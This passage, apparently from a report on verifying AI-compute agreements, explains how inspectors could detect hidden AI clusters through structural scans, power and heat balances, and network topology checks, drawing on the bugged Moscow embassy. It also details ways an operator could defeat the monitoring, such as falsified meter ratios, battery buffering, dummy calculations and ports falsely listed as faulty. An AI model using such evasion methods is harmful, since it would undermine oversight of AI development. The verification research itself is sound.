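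The antenna also has to be close to the surface. When the team raised the laboratory's radar from 15 to 30 centimeters above the ground, the metal plate disappeared from the image. In a data hall with a raised floor, inspectors would therefore have to lift the tiles and put the antenna on the slab, and they could not scan under a row of racks until someone moved the racks.

### Heat, radiation, tracing signals and small cameras

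An infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off. The IAEA's model can distinguish temperatures 0.1 degrees Celsius apart at around 30 degrees, and Jung and colleagues report that such cameras can reveal warm pipework, sometimes even through a wall. A rough calculation shows how a hidden room might look. In steady conditions, the far side of a partition is warmer than it would otherwise be by

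U × ΔT / h

where U is the heat that passes through each square meter of the wall per degree of difference, ΔT is the difference between the two rooms, and h is the rate at which the surface passes heat to the hall. Suppose the hidden room is 10 degrees warmer and h is 8 watts per square meter per degree. A bare plasterboard partition with a U of 2 would be 2.5 degrees warmer, and a well-insulated one with a U of 0.35 would be about 0.4 degrees warmer. The camera could register both. But hot air from the declared racks can warm a wall by several degrees too, so inspectors would have to look for a pattern that the racks don't explain.

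The method finds a hidden cluster only while it is running or still warm. Fibers give off no noticeable heat. Readings from shiny metal, including many cable trays and air ducts, are unreliable because the metal reflects heat from its surroundings.

Radiography works even when everything is switched off. Technicians place an X-ray or gamma-ray source on one side of a wall and a detector on the other, and the image shows where the wall absorbs more or less radiation. Concrete halves the gamma rays from cobalt-60, a common industrial source, about every 6 centimeters, so a wall 30 centimeters thick lets through roughly 3 percent. Behind an empty conduit 10 centimeters across, the radiation would be about three times as strong as behind solid wall, an easy difference to see. Behind a plastic cable 12 millimeters thick, it would be only about 7 percent stronger, and scattered radiation or a nearby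 steel bar could easily hide the difference.

To radiograph a slab or wall, technicians need access to both sides, so they cannot examine a slab that rests on soil or a basement wall with earth behind it. Everyone also has to leave the area during an exposure.

Cable tracing answers a narrower question, namely where a particular cable goes. A technician applies an alternating current to a metal conductor and follows its magnetic field with a handheld receiver. The field of a long, straight cable weakens in proportion to distance, so a receiver with two coils, one above the other, can estimate the depth:

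depth below the lower coil = coil spacing / (lower reading / upper reading − 1)

If the coils are 0.4 meters apart and the lower one reads 1.5 times as much as the upper one, the cable is 0.4 / (1.5 − 1) = 0.8 meters below the lower coil. The calculation assumes that only one cable carries the signal. In a full cable tray, the current spreads to neighboring cables and to the tray itself, and the technician may follow the wrong cable.

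A fiber cable with no metal in it can't carry a tracing current. If its duct has room, a technician can push a rod with a small transmitter through the duct and trace the transmitter instead. Optical tests of the fiber itself belong to the network checks. In trays, inspectors may do best to count the cables. If 40 cables enter a section of tray and 41 come out, one joined along the way, and someone can open the tray to find where.

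A borescope, a narrow camera on a rod or flexible tube, gives a direct view of a cavity through a small hole. *Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy Office Building in Moscow* (Carino, Gross and colleagues, 1987) describes a building whose concrete columns came in one-story sections. Builders were supposed to fill the joints between sections with grout. The engineers drilled 12-millimeter holes and looked inside. Along one line of columns, five of seven joints had significant gaps, and some of these had looked properly finished from the outside.

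The view through a drilled hole is the best evidence available from inside a wall, but it covers only the space around the hole. In Moscow, brick or plaster covered many of the joints, and the engineers had to remove it before they could drill. An inspector in a data hall would have the same trouble with wall panels and insulation, and would need some other basis for choosing where to drill.

### The American embassy in Moscow

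Those engineers were checking only whether the building was safe to occupy. The larger problem was that Soviet workers had built listening devices into its structure. A 1972 agreement had made this much easier. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the agreement had the Soviet Union build the foundation and structure with its own materials and left only the interior finishing of the top four floors entirely to the Americans. Two American partnerships designed the building, and the Soviet contractor Sojuzvneshstrojimport did the detailed structural design and began construction in 1979.

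The Soviet Union was building its own embassy in Washington at the time and supervised the work very differently. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares the two sites. In Washington, the Soviets accepted only concrete poured on site, and they inspected all materials before use. They had about 30 people watching 100 American workers. In Moscow, 20 to 30 Americans watched 600 to 800 Soviet workers, and factories cast the concrete parts without American supervision. The Americans also installed perimeter sensors and cameras, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them.

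The first warnings seem to have come from intelligence sources. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by a senior member of the House Intelligence Committee, says that a Soviet defector revealed the plan in 1980 and that the Americans confirmed it in 1982 and 1983. A National Security Agency team was among those that examined the site in 1982, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). But construction continued until August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete.

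The Senate committee acknowledged that the inspection began in earnest only then. Technical teams worked around the clock in an unheated shell, in silence because some of the devices might be active. They found an extensive surveillance system within the structure but could not establish that they had found all of it. The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* reported that experts expected to need two to five years just to learn whether they could neutralize the devices. Hyde wrote that by 1990 further examination had become prohibitively slow and expensive, partly because engineers feared that the cutting had already weakened the building.

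The Senate committee concluded that nothing short of demolition could give adequate assurance. By then the government had spent about $23 million on the office building. Hyde listed the estimates for a remedy:

| Option | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million |
| Demolish and rebuild | $270 million |
| Finish the building and add a secure annex | $320–350 million |

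*U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, says that even the $270 million might have been too low, because the design was incomplete and delays were likely. The government eventually replaced the upper floors with four new ones and a penthouse, for which Congress approved $240 million. Contractors with Top Secret clearances did the work, and armed guards escorted the materials. The embassy opened in 2000, after total spending of more than $370 million, with the old lower floors reserved for public business and other work that needed little security.

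In December 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the American ambassador the plans of the listening system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the ambassador replied that people would assume the KGB had revealed three-quarters of the devices and kept the rest secret. The plans may well have been complete, but nobody could confirm that without taking the building apart. The operator of an existing data hall would have the same difficulty proving that an honest declaration was complete after years of suspicion.

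In one respect, the comparison makes the task look harder than it is. A listening device is small and needs little power, and even one that the Americans missed could have been very damaging. An undeclared conduit in a data hall does no harm unless it leads to machines, and a 28-rack cluster is far too large to cast into a beam. The listening device is more like a single fiber that carries data past the network taps.

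### Supervising new construction

Current American rules for secure rooms provide for supervision from the start. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications for ICD 705, the source of the Fixed Facility Checklist, require an approved construction security plan and a site security manager to carry it out. At sites abroad, officials can add construction surveillance technicians, Americans with Top Secret clearances and building experience who watch uncleared workers and inspect materials. When nobody can inspect a material thoroughly, buyers can select it at random from bulk stock that the supplier has not set aside for the project, a protection that the factory-made concrete parts in Moscow lacked.

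The rules also require builders to keep openings in the room's perimeter to a minimum and to seal them. Cables and pipes should preferably enter at one point, and services for other parts of the building may not cross the room without approval. Builders must fill and cap any spare conduit they leave for later use. Ducts with a cross-section of more than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimeters) generally need steel bars and an access port through which an inspector can see the bars.

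Most of this would suit a data hall, but the size limit for ducts would not, because it is meant to stop a person from crawling through. The 100-millimeter sleeve in the earlier example has a cross-section of about 79 square centimeters, an eighth of the limit, and could hold thousands of fibers. A data-hall rule would have to cover openings of any size.

Watching every worker would take a lot of inspectors. At the ratio the Soviets used at their Washington embassy, a site with 1,000 workers would need 300. At the ratio the Americans used at their Moscow embassy, it would need only 25 to 50, but that approach clearly failed. It would be more practical to require builders to stop and wait for inspectors before they pour a slab, close a wall, backfill a trench or lay a raised floor. Inspectors could photograph and scan everything still in view, and return at random just before builders cover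 it, as inspectors did at Rokkasho.

These stops would delay construction, and each day of delay on a large AI site is expensive. The parties could limit the delay by agreeing, for example, that builders may proceed if no inspector arrives within 24 hours of a notice. Prefabricated walls and equipment modules need a different arrangement, because they arrive already closed. Inspectors could visit the factory, or choose a few pieces at random from each delivery and have them opened.

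### Halls that already exist

Inspectors who arrive after construction cannot recover most of this evidence. Photographs, delivery records and site diaries are a poor substitute. In Moscow, Carino and colleagues had daily inspection reports, monthly progress reports and videotapes. Although nobody had falsified these records, the reports contained no sign of major structural problems, and the tapes showed little of the office building. The engineers discovered the extent of the empty joints only when they went to the site.

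A thorough search for undeclared conduits in an operating hall would mean opening walls, lifting floors and moving racks, which would take much of the hall out of service. Few operators would accept that. A regime that required the same assurance for old and new halls would therefore either exclude the old ones or provide much less certainty about all of them.

It would be more sensible to rely less on the old structure. Inspectors could ask the operator to move the declared cables out of the walls and slabs and into open trays. The operator would then fill and cap the emptied conduits, as ICD 705 requires for spare ones. Any cable later found inside a wall would need an explanation, because no declared cable should be there.

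Another possibility is to move the monitored boundary outward. For a freestanding building the size of the hypothetical hall, a trench 5 meters from the walls would be 220 meters long. It would expose every conduit leaving the building above the trench's depth, including empty plastic ones that radar might miss. But digging around live power and water lines is slow and risky, and the trench would miss deeper conduits. The method is also of little use for a hall that shares walls with other tenants, unless the boundary includes those tenants too.

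The parties could also match the use of each space to their confidence in it, roughly as the Americans finally did in Moscow. The largest clusters would go into halls that inspectors had watched being built from the foundations up, and older halls could hold smaller clusters. Operators would resist this at the start of an agreement, when most of their capacity would be in older buildings. But that share should fall as they build new halls, and a refit that empties an old hall would give inspectors another chance to examine its bare walls and floor.

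All of these checks could still miss a forgotten or hidden conduit. But the 28-rack cluster would also need about 4,700 amperes at 415 volts, and radar and tracing equipment can find the thick metal conductors that carry this current far more easily than a fiber.

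## Checking the power system against its single-line diagram

Unless a hidden cluster has its own generators, the heavy conductors that feed it branch off the declared electrical system at a point where the single-line diagram shows no branch. Inspectors can look for that point by tracing the circuits. They can also measure the power entering the hall and subtract what the declared equipment uses, which is quicker but easier for an operator to defeat.

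### From the grid connection to the racks

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how power reaches about 83,000 accelerators at a 150-megawatt site owned by Meta. The site has five buildings with four data halls each, and three main switchboards supply each hall. Each main switchboard can carry about 3 megawatts and feeds smaller switchboards. These feed panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, and the panels feed the racks.

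Inspectors could check a similar system stage by stage.

| Stage | By sight | By nameplate | By measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Incoming lines, substation transformers | Voltage, capacity | Total incoming power |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Outgoing cables, spare positions | Breaker ratings | Current in each cable |
| Hall transformers | Number, cables on both sides | Capacity, voltages, serial number | Input minus output, which is the loss |
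| Main switchboards | Breakers behind every door | Breaker and busbar ratings | Current in each branch |
| Batteries and generators | Cabinets, fuel tanks, transfer switches | Power, running time | Discharge test, fuel use |
| Panels and busways | Connection points, used or empty | Current rating | Current in against current out |
| Racks | Type and number of trays, power feeds | Power-supply ratings | Power on each feed |

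Inspectors can count the trays in each rack. An NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, and 9 switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Meta spreads 72 accelerators of a related model over two racks and puts four racks of cooling equipment beside them. An entry listing only "72 accelerators" would fit both arrangements, so the declaration has to name the type of rack.

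Nameplate ratings limit how much load a circuit can carry for long. Ardestani and colleagues describe a panel that tolerates a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes but trips after a minute at a 40 percent overload. Inspectors should also read the trip setting on large breakers, because technicians can often adjust it. They can't just add the ratings together, though, because it is normal for the combined rating of the panels to exceed that of the switchboard above them. Meta deliberately installs panels this way and relies on planning and software to keep the actual load within limits.

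Spare capacity is more informative. At the Meta site, the planned load left an average of about 160 kilowatts free on each main switchboard, or 480 kilowatts for a hall with three. That would supply four hidden racks. A 28-rack cluster would need another switchboard or have to displace declared machines. Halls with two complete supplies have far more spare capacity, as the hypothetical hall showed. A low planned load is also weak evidence if the operator wrote the plan.

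The current entering a panel must equal the current leaving it. A panel that feeds three declared racks at 181 amperes each should take in about 543 amperes. If it takes in 710, something else is drawing as much power as a 120-kilowatt rack. A handheld clamp meter, which measures current from the magnetic field around a conductor, would show the difference even with an error of 2 percent. But the inspector has to open the panel and find every conductor, including any that an electrician connected ahead of the operator's own meter.

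Staff can confirm where a circuit ends by switching it off and seeing which rack loses a feed. The hypothetical hall has 128 rack feeds, so testing them all at five minutes each would take about 11 hours. A rack with a healthy second feed should keep running throughout, but operators will worry that a second feed is faulty, which is a good reason to do the test before the computers arrive.

### Testing before the hall opens

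Contractors usually test, or commission, a new electrical system in stages. Manufacturers test switchgear and battery systems at the factory, often with the customer watching. On site, contractors check serial numbers, measure cable insulation, and pass test currents through breakers to confirm that they trip when they should. Finally, they test everything together. Load banks, which are large electric heaters, draw power in place of the racks while staff cut the grid supply and watch the batteries and generators take over.

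This last test would be the most useful one for an inspector to witness. Load banks set to 130 kilowatts at all 64 rack positions would draw a total of 8.32 megawatts, and both sides could calibrate the meters against that known load. Staff could then switch off one circuit at a time without disrupting anyone's work. With every declared circuit off, the incoming meter should show only the small consumption of transformers, controls and lighting. The test would miss a hidden circuit with nothing running on it, so someone still has to look behind the doors.

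Inspectors who arrive later can reuse some of the records. Factory reports connect serial numbers to ratings, and a breaker test sheet may list a breaker that the single-line diagram omits. The load-bank report shows how much power the hall could carry on the day of the test. If contractors tested it at 12 megawatts and the operator now declares equipment for 8, the inspectors should ask what the other 4 were for. Redundancy or planned growth might explain the difference.

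Records from before an agreement are particularly useful because the contractors who wrote them had less reason to hide anything from a future inspector. But they cannot show what an electrician has added since. Inspectors could repeat a few tests on randomly chosen circuits. They would learn more from a wiring mismatch than from a slightly different insulation reading, which humidity can cause.

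### The energy balance

All the power that enters a hall has to go somewhere:

incoming power = racks + storage and network + cooling + losses + unexplained remainder

Batteries add a term when charging or discharging. In the hypothetical hall, the operator declares 8.32 megawatts for the accelerator racks. The other loads and the errors below are illustrative.

| Item | Power | Assumed error | Error in kilowatts |
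|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming supply | 10.70 MW | 0.5% | 54 |
| Accelerator racks | 8.32 MW | 0.5% | 42 |
| Storage and network | 0.80 MW | 2% | 16 |
| Cooling | 1.20 MW | 1% | 12 |
| Transformer and battery-system losses | 0.38 MW | 10% | 38 |

The error on the racks alone is 42 kilowatts, about a third of one rack's draw. If the five errors are independent standard errors, the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of 80 kilowatts and a 95 percent margin of about 157 kilowatts. The hidden cluster would draw 3.4 megawatts, or about 3.9 megawatts with its share of cooling and losses, which would leave a remainder about 25 times the margin.

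Good meters are accurate enough for this. International standards for electricity meters include classes 0.2S and 0.5S, which limit the error to 0.2 and 0.5 percent over most of the working range. Large installations also need current transformers, which reduce thousands of amperes to the few a meter can handle. These add their own error, which for a class 0.5 transformer may reach 1.5 percent at a twentieth of its rated current. This error therefore matters most on lightly loaded feeds, such as the backup half of a duplicated supply.

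The position of the meters also matters. At a 1-gigawatt campus, an error of 0.5 percent is 5 megawatts, which is the power draw of 38 declared racks and more than that of the whole hidden cluster. For a panel with three racks, the same percentage error is only 2 kilowatts. Sixty-four rack meters with independent errors would measure the total more accurately than one meter, with a combined error of about 5 kilowatts. If they all had the same factory bias, the errors would add up to the full 42 kilowatts.

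Inspectors have to measure how much power the racks draw, because published figures are a poor guide to it. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during AI training, cites a specification of 120 kilowatts for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Meta budgeted 49.2 kilowatts for a rack with 36 of the same accelerators, which comes to 98.4 for 72. It had limited each accelerator to 960 of a possible 1,200 watts so that it could fit more of them within its power supply. If the racks in the hypothetical hall drew 18 percent less than their declared 130 kilowatts, a balance based on the declared figures would include about 1.5 megawatts that those racks weren't using. The operator could run 12 hidden racks on that power, and the balance would show no remainder.

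Racks report their own power use, but Ardestani and colleagues found that these readings were consistently too high compared with measurements from an oscilloscope and from sensors at the panels. They reduced the error by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. Overstated rack power hides undeclared loads. In the hypothetical hall, a 5 percent bias would hide 416 kilowatts, the load of three racks.

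Separate rack meters are already in commercial use. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) checks the power figures reported by the chips against readings that the cloud company Nebius took every 20 seconds or every minute. It also uses those readings to estimate how much power the processors, storage and network equipment added.

### Measuring the same power as heat

Inspectors can check the electrical figure with thermometers and flow meters, using the same formula that gave the declared cooling flow. With all 64 racks at full power and a temperature rise of 10 degrees, about 199 kilograms of water should flow per second. If the flow meter is accurate to 1 percent and each of two thermometers to 0.1 degrees, the temperature rise has an error of 1.4 percent and the calculated heat has an error of about 1.7 percent. That is 144 kilowatts, a little more than the power of one rack. With a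 rise of only 5 degrees, the error in the calculated heat would be about 250 kilowatts.

Nuclear inspectors already use this method. The IAEA's 2019 article *Verifying the Research* describes a monitor that measures coolant flow and heat at research reactors to calculate how much plutonium a reactor is producing. Fishman (2024) describes the same heat calculation for a 5-megawatt Canadian research reactor, whose power is between that of the hidden cluster and that of the hypothetical hall.

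The calculation depends on what is in the pipes. Many cooling loops contain antifreeze, and water mixed with 25 percent propylene glycol holds roughly 5 percent less heat per kilogram than pure water. An inspector who assumed pure water would overestimate the heat by about 400 kilowatts, so the two sides would need to take a sample of the coolant. They should also average the readings over an hour or so, because warm water takes time to travel from the racks to the meter.

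Some halls have no suitable pipe. The Meta site has no building-wide liquid cooling, and equipment beside the racks passes their heat to the air. Removing 8.32 megawatts with air that warms by 10 degrees takes roughly 700 cubic meters per second, spread over many fans and openings. Measuring that airflow to within a few percent would be very hard, so inspectors might do better to add electrical meters instead.

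The heat balance is worth doing where practical because it doesn't depend on where the electricity came from. If a hidden cluster ran on an undeclared generator but shared the hall's chillers, its heat would appear in the heat balance, but its electricity use would not appear in the incoming power. If the cluster also had its own chillers, both balances could still close perfectly.

### Why totals cannot replace tracing

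A generator is the simplest way around the incoming meter. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that monitoring through the electricity company requires the company's cooperation and would miss off-grid generation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers large-scale covert generation possible, since reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The 28-rack cluster needs much less, but diesel generators supplying 3.9 megawatts would burn 23,000 liters a day at about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so guards would notice the tankers. A buried gas pipe would be much less conspicuous. Baker and colleagues therefore say that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the power readings with the cooling and electrical equipment.

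Batteries can hide a cluster's power draw from a short measurement. An operator who expected a four-hour inspection could run the hidden cluster from about 16 megawatt-hours of storage and recharge it after the inspectors left. Continuous metering would detect the recharging if the meter were between the battery and its power supply. Inspectors therefore need to check where the batteries connect by reading the diagram and following the cables.

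The declared load also changes over time. After testing, Meta raised the power limit of each accelerator from 960 to 1,020 watts. The same software change across the hypothetical hall's 4,096 accelerators would add about 246 kilowatts, as much as two hidden racks, without any new equipment. Cooling at the Meta site used more power in summer and at times exceeded the planned level. Inspectors can handle such changes by comparing energy rather than momentary power and by reading every meter over the same hour, since comparing rack readings from one day with incoming supply from another would be nearly useless.

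The most serious weakness is that the operator usually owns the meters. Each meter must be set to the ratio of its current transformers. If the real ratio is 5,000 to 5 and someone enters 4,000 to 5, every reading is 20 percent too low. With the hidden cluster running, the hypothetical hall would draw about 14.6 megawatts, but the meter would show 11.7. That one setting would hide nearly three of the 3.9 missing megawatts, and the rest might look plausible if the operator also overstated its cooling.

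The electricity company's meter offers a partial check, because the company bills from it and wants it to record all the power used. This check is weaker if the operator's government also controls the company. Inspectors could be more confident in readings from their own meters on the main feeds, with seals on the current transformers and their wiring, and a known test load to confirm the readings. The operator would reasonably want to examine those meters for spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner inspect a random sample of the meters, and having inspectors read the logs on site under supervision.

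Even a sealed, accurate meter measures only the power through the conductor it is attached to, so inspectors have to trace the circuits to establish that no other conductor bypasses the meter.

### From power to computing

A power balance that closes shows that electricity went to the declared machines, but those machines could still be doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did and check that the declared work explains almost all of it. Using sensors outside the chips, inspectors could count the hours the chips were active and compare them with the time efficient software would need for the declared work. They could also estimate the number of operations from the power used, or check whether the pattern of power over time fits the declaration.

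The conversion is difficult because chips use anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their capacity. Baker and colleagues give no single margin of error, but they expect the method to suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared fraction. They also expect finer metering to reduce the error. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center. One sensor per rack would be more precise, but measuring every chip might mean redesigning servers and making millions of sensors.

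Later measurements suggest that the margin is large. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a trusted power meter could fail to rule out on NVIDIA A100 chips. They express it as a fraction β of what the machine could do in the declared number format:

β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, and r_hidden is the energy of a hidden operation. b allows for uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how much faster the hidden operations run. The first expression limits hidden work by energy and the second by time.

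For declared work in a common 16-bit format, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a spread of 1.09 that depends mostly on the numbers being multiplied. Hidden 8-bit operations could use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. With h at 0.42 and b at 0.26, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16. The chip has 58 percent of its time left and can run 8-bit operations twice as fast, so the time limit is also 1.16. In this worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the whole machine could do in its declared format.

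The worst case assumes that the operator gets every advantage at once, which may be impossible. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. If that fraction held across the hypothetical hall, which nobody has tested, the hidden work would equal the output of about 1,700 accelerators. The hidden work used 8-bit operations, which Kimpson and colleagues consider unsuitable for the main training of a leading model.

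The limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors also re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and assume that the hidden work resembles one of two AI calculations the researchers measured. No deployable method exists for observing the clock from outside, and without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. The figures come from individual chips of one model, and the researchers have no equivalent for a whole facility.

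Changes in power draw over time may reveal more than the total. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a facility meter that took at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, their method detected at least 96 percent of them in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a main training run. Against the most effective of eight ways of hiding, it still detected 87 percent of runs over a day. Hiding runs this way also raised the computing needed for small training runs by 93 to 267 percent.

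These results may not hold in real power systems. Most of the simulated tests assumed that the signal reached the meter unchanged, but batteries could smooth it. Meta already removes the swings for a legitimate reason, because they can disturb the grid. Its software fills the pauses with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 watts per accelerator. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. An inspector who saw a steady power draw therefore could not conclude that no training was under way.

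Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a model to recognize permitted work from the measured current of one NVIDIA H200 chip and flag anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is much better than the energy totals allow, but the operator in the test did not adapt its methods to the detector.

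The weak point was the recording of permitted work, which set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the recording, the system no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recording. They would also have to check the server for a second power cable, because the sensor cannot measure current that reaches the chip by another route.

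## Checking the network against its declared topology

An undeclared cable can bypass a network tap just as an undeclared circuit can bypass a power meter. Comparing records with the declared layout is easier for networks than for power, because switches can already list the devices directly connected to them, and operators routinely compare those lists with their plans while building a cluster. However, the operator also programs the switches, so it could make them report false lists.

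### Comparing two lists of links

In a common design for AI clusters, each accelerator's network card plugs into a leaf switch, and every leaf switch connects to every spine switch in the layer above. The operator declares these links port by port. Inspectors need a second list of the links actually in place.

On Ethernet networks, devices can produce this list with the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device regularly sends a short message out of every port, giving its own name and the port's number. The device at the other end stores the message, so collecting the stored messages from all the switches produces a list of links. On InfiniBand, another type of network common in AI clusters, a program called ibnetdiscover queries the nearest switch, then each device it finds there, and continues until it finds nothing new. In a sample file that NVIDIA made with a related program,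 each port has one line listing the speed of the link and the device and port at the far end.

If both lists use the same names, the comparison is simple. A link that appears only in the declaration is missing from the hall, and a link that appears only in the discovered list is extra. Part of the result for one leaf switch might look like this:

| Port on leaf 7 | Declared neighbor | Discovered neighbor | Result |
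|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Accelerator 396 | Unlisted device | Unknown neighbor |
| 65 | Spine 1, port 13 | Spine 1, port 13 | Match |
| 66 | Spine 1, port 14 | Spine 2, port 13 | Wrong neighbor |
| 67 | Spine 2, port 13 | Spine 1, port 14 | Wrong neighbor |
| 68 | Spine 2, port 14 | None | Missing link |

Someone has probably swapped the cables in ports 66 and 67. *A3* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2020) points out that miswiring can leave every device with the right number of links, so inspectors can't find it just by counting the links at each switch.

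Network vendors supply software that does the whole comparison. With NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool, the operator loads the planned topology, installs small monitoring programs on the switches and servers, and gets a result of pass, fail or incomplete for each planned link. The programs check the links about every ten seconds, and the tool flags wrong neighbors or ports and unplugged or extra cables. The plan can be a workbook with separate sheets for devices, links, floor layout and server details. This format would be a good starting point for the network part of a declaration. Oracle's *Using the verify-topology Utility* describes a simpler program that finds cables that are missing, badly seated or connected to the wrong endpoint.

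*A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that compare the planned links with ibnetdiscover's output and can flag errors while technicians are still plugging in cables. Inspectors could use such software before a hall is finished.

The software has gaps even when everyone is honest. NVIDIA's tool doesn't check for wrong neighbors or extra cables on NVLink, the company's short-range connection between accelerators. A separate NVIDIA procedure, *InfiniBand Cable Validation*, confirms that each device has the expected neighbors but doesn't verify traffic flows. A matching topology therefore shows the routes data could take, but its actual route depends on the switches' settings.

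Names are another problem, because they are only text that the operator can edit. Without reliable names, inspectors have to match the two graphs by their shape. Zhang and colleagues express this as a search for the matching π, which pairs each device in one graph with a device in the other, that gives the smallest difference:

d(π) = Σ | a₁(u,v) − a₂(π(u),π(v)) |

Here a₁(u,v) is 1 if devices u and v share a link in the first graph and 0 if they don't, a₂ is defined the same way for the second graph, and the sum covers every pair of devices. With 96 switches there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible matchings. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method works for every graph.

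Zhang and colleagues used the regular structure of the fat tree, a common layered design, to make the problem manageable. For a fat tree of k-port switches, their method finds the smallest set of corrections as long as fewer than k/2 links are wrong. With 128-port switches, it can handle up to 63 wrong links. In their tests, an earlier general-purpose method identified the faulty links with at most 12 percent accuracy.

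Every leaf switch in a correctly wired fat tree has an equivalent position, so an inspector can't work out from the graph's shape alone which switch is in which rack. Someone has to read the serial numbers in the hall and match them to the names in the list.

### How often cables are wrong for innocent reasons

No large operator appears to have published the share of cables that its technicians connect wrongly. *Jellyfish* (2011), a paper on randomly wired networks, uses a figure of 10 percent, but only to show that mistakes would be cheap to fix. It assumes that cabling is half the cost of a network and labor is a tenth of the cost of cabling, so redoing a tenth of the work would add 0.5 percent to the network's cost.

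The most useful account is *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by the AI company Imbue, which describes setting up a cluster almost the same size as the hypothetical hall. Imbue and its partners installed 4,088 accelerators in 511 computers, with 320 InfiniBand switches and more than 12,000 connections. About 10 percent of the machines failed to start at first. The causes included miswired or unplugged Ethernet cables, broken power supplies, faulty drives and missing internal wires, but Imbue doesn't say how many machines each cause affected.

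The worst wiring error at Imbue was a faulty design for the top layer of switches, which split the intended single network into eight with no path between them. The team found the mistake by reading the wiring list, had the connections redone, and added checks against the new design. An inspector who compared every port with the original list could have passed every cable, so inspectors should also ask whether the declared network would work. If it wouldn't, the operator may have declared a network that it doesn't intend to use.

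Broken links add more discrepancies. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that a "non-negligible portion" of the hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables in a large cluster malfunction, and that operators disable the faulty ones to protect performance. Later failures are less common. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's figure that 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and switches fail each month. In a hall with 4,096 such links, that would be two or three a month.

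A dishonest operator could list a working port as faulty and use it for something else, because nobody expects a faulty port to appear in the discovered topology. Inspectors could ask staff to unplug and cap every disabled port. This takes a few minutes per port and also makes the number of free ports easy to check.

### Counting the ports

Free ports matter because every cable needs one at each end. In a non-blocking network, each leaf switch has as much capacity toward the spine as toward its accelerators, so all the accelerators can communicate at full speed at once. Suppose the hypothetical hall has 4,096 accelerators with one network port each, and 128-port switches in two non-blocking layers:

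- Each leaf switch uses 64 ports for accelerators and 64 for the spine, so the hall needs 4,096 / 64 = 64 leaf switches.
- These have 64 × 64 = 4,096 links to the spine. A spine switch takes 128 of them, so the hall needs 4,096 / 128 = 32 spine switches.
- With the 4,096 links to accelerators, the network has 8,192 links.

The 96 switches have 12,288 ports. The accelerator links use 4,096 of them and the links between switches use the other 8,192, two per link, so no port is free. An operator who wanted to add a link would have to unplug a declared one or install undeclared equipment.

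The same calculation gives results in line with Imbue's figures for its cluster. With 64-port switches in three non-blocking layers, 4,096 accelerator ports would require 128 + 128 + 64 = 320 switches and 12,288 links. But the cluster had eight fewer accelerators because it needed some of the connections for the computers that manage the network. The hypothetical hall would also have to give up a few accelerators for the same reason, unless its switches had the dedicated management port that NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* describes on newer models. That port would need its own line in the declaration.

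Most real halls would have more room for an extra cable. Two more leaf switches, bought for future growth, would add 256 free ports. Technicians can also split some fast ports into several slower ones with a branching cable, so inspectors would have to count the connections each socket can support.

Oversubscription makes a much larger difference. An oversubscribed network has less capacity toward the spine than toward the accelerators, which saves money if they seldom all communicate at once. Suppose the operator keeps the 64 leaf switches but gives each 32 links to the spine instead of 64. The hall then needs only 16 spine switches, and the leaf switches have 64 × 32 = 2,048 free ports, enough to connect all 2,016 accelerators in the 28-rack hidden cluster.

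The count also covers only the compute fabric. Imbue's machines had one Ethernet network for data and saved models, and another for controlling power supplies and basic settings. If the hypothetical hall has eight accelerators in each server, its 512 servers and 96 switches need 608 management ports. Thirteen 48-port switches would provide 624, leaving 16 free before any are used to connect those switches to each other. A management link is far too slow for training a large model across two clusters, but it could carry the small amount of text that inference needs. Inspectors therefore have to repeat the count for the storage, management and outside networks, and include unused ports on the servers' own network cards.

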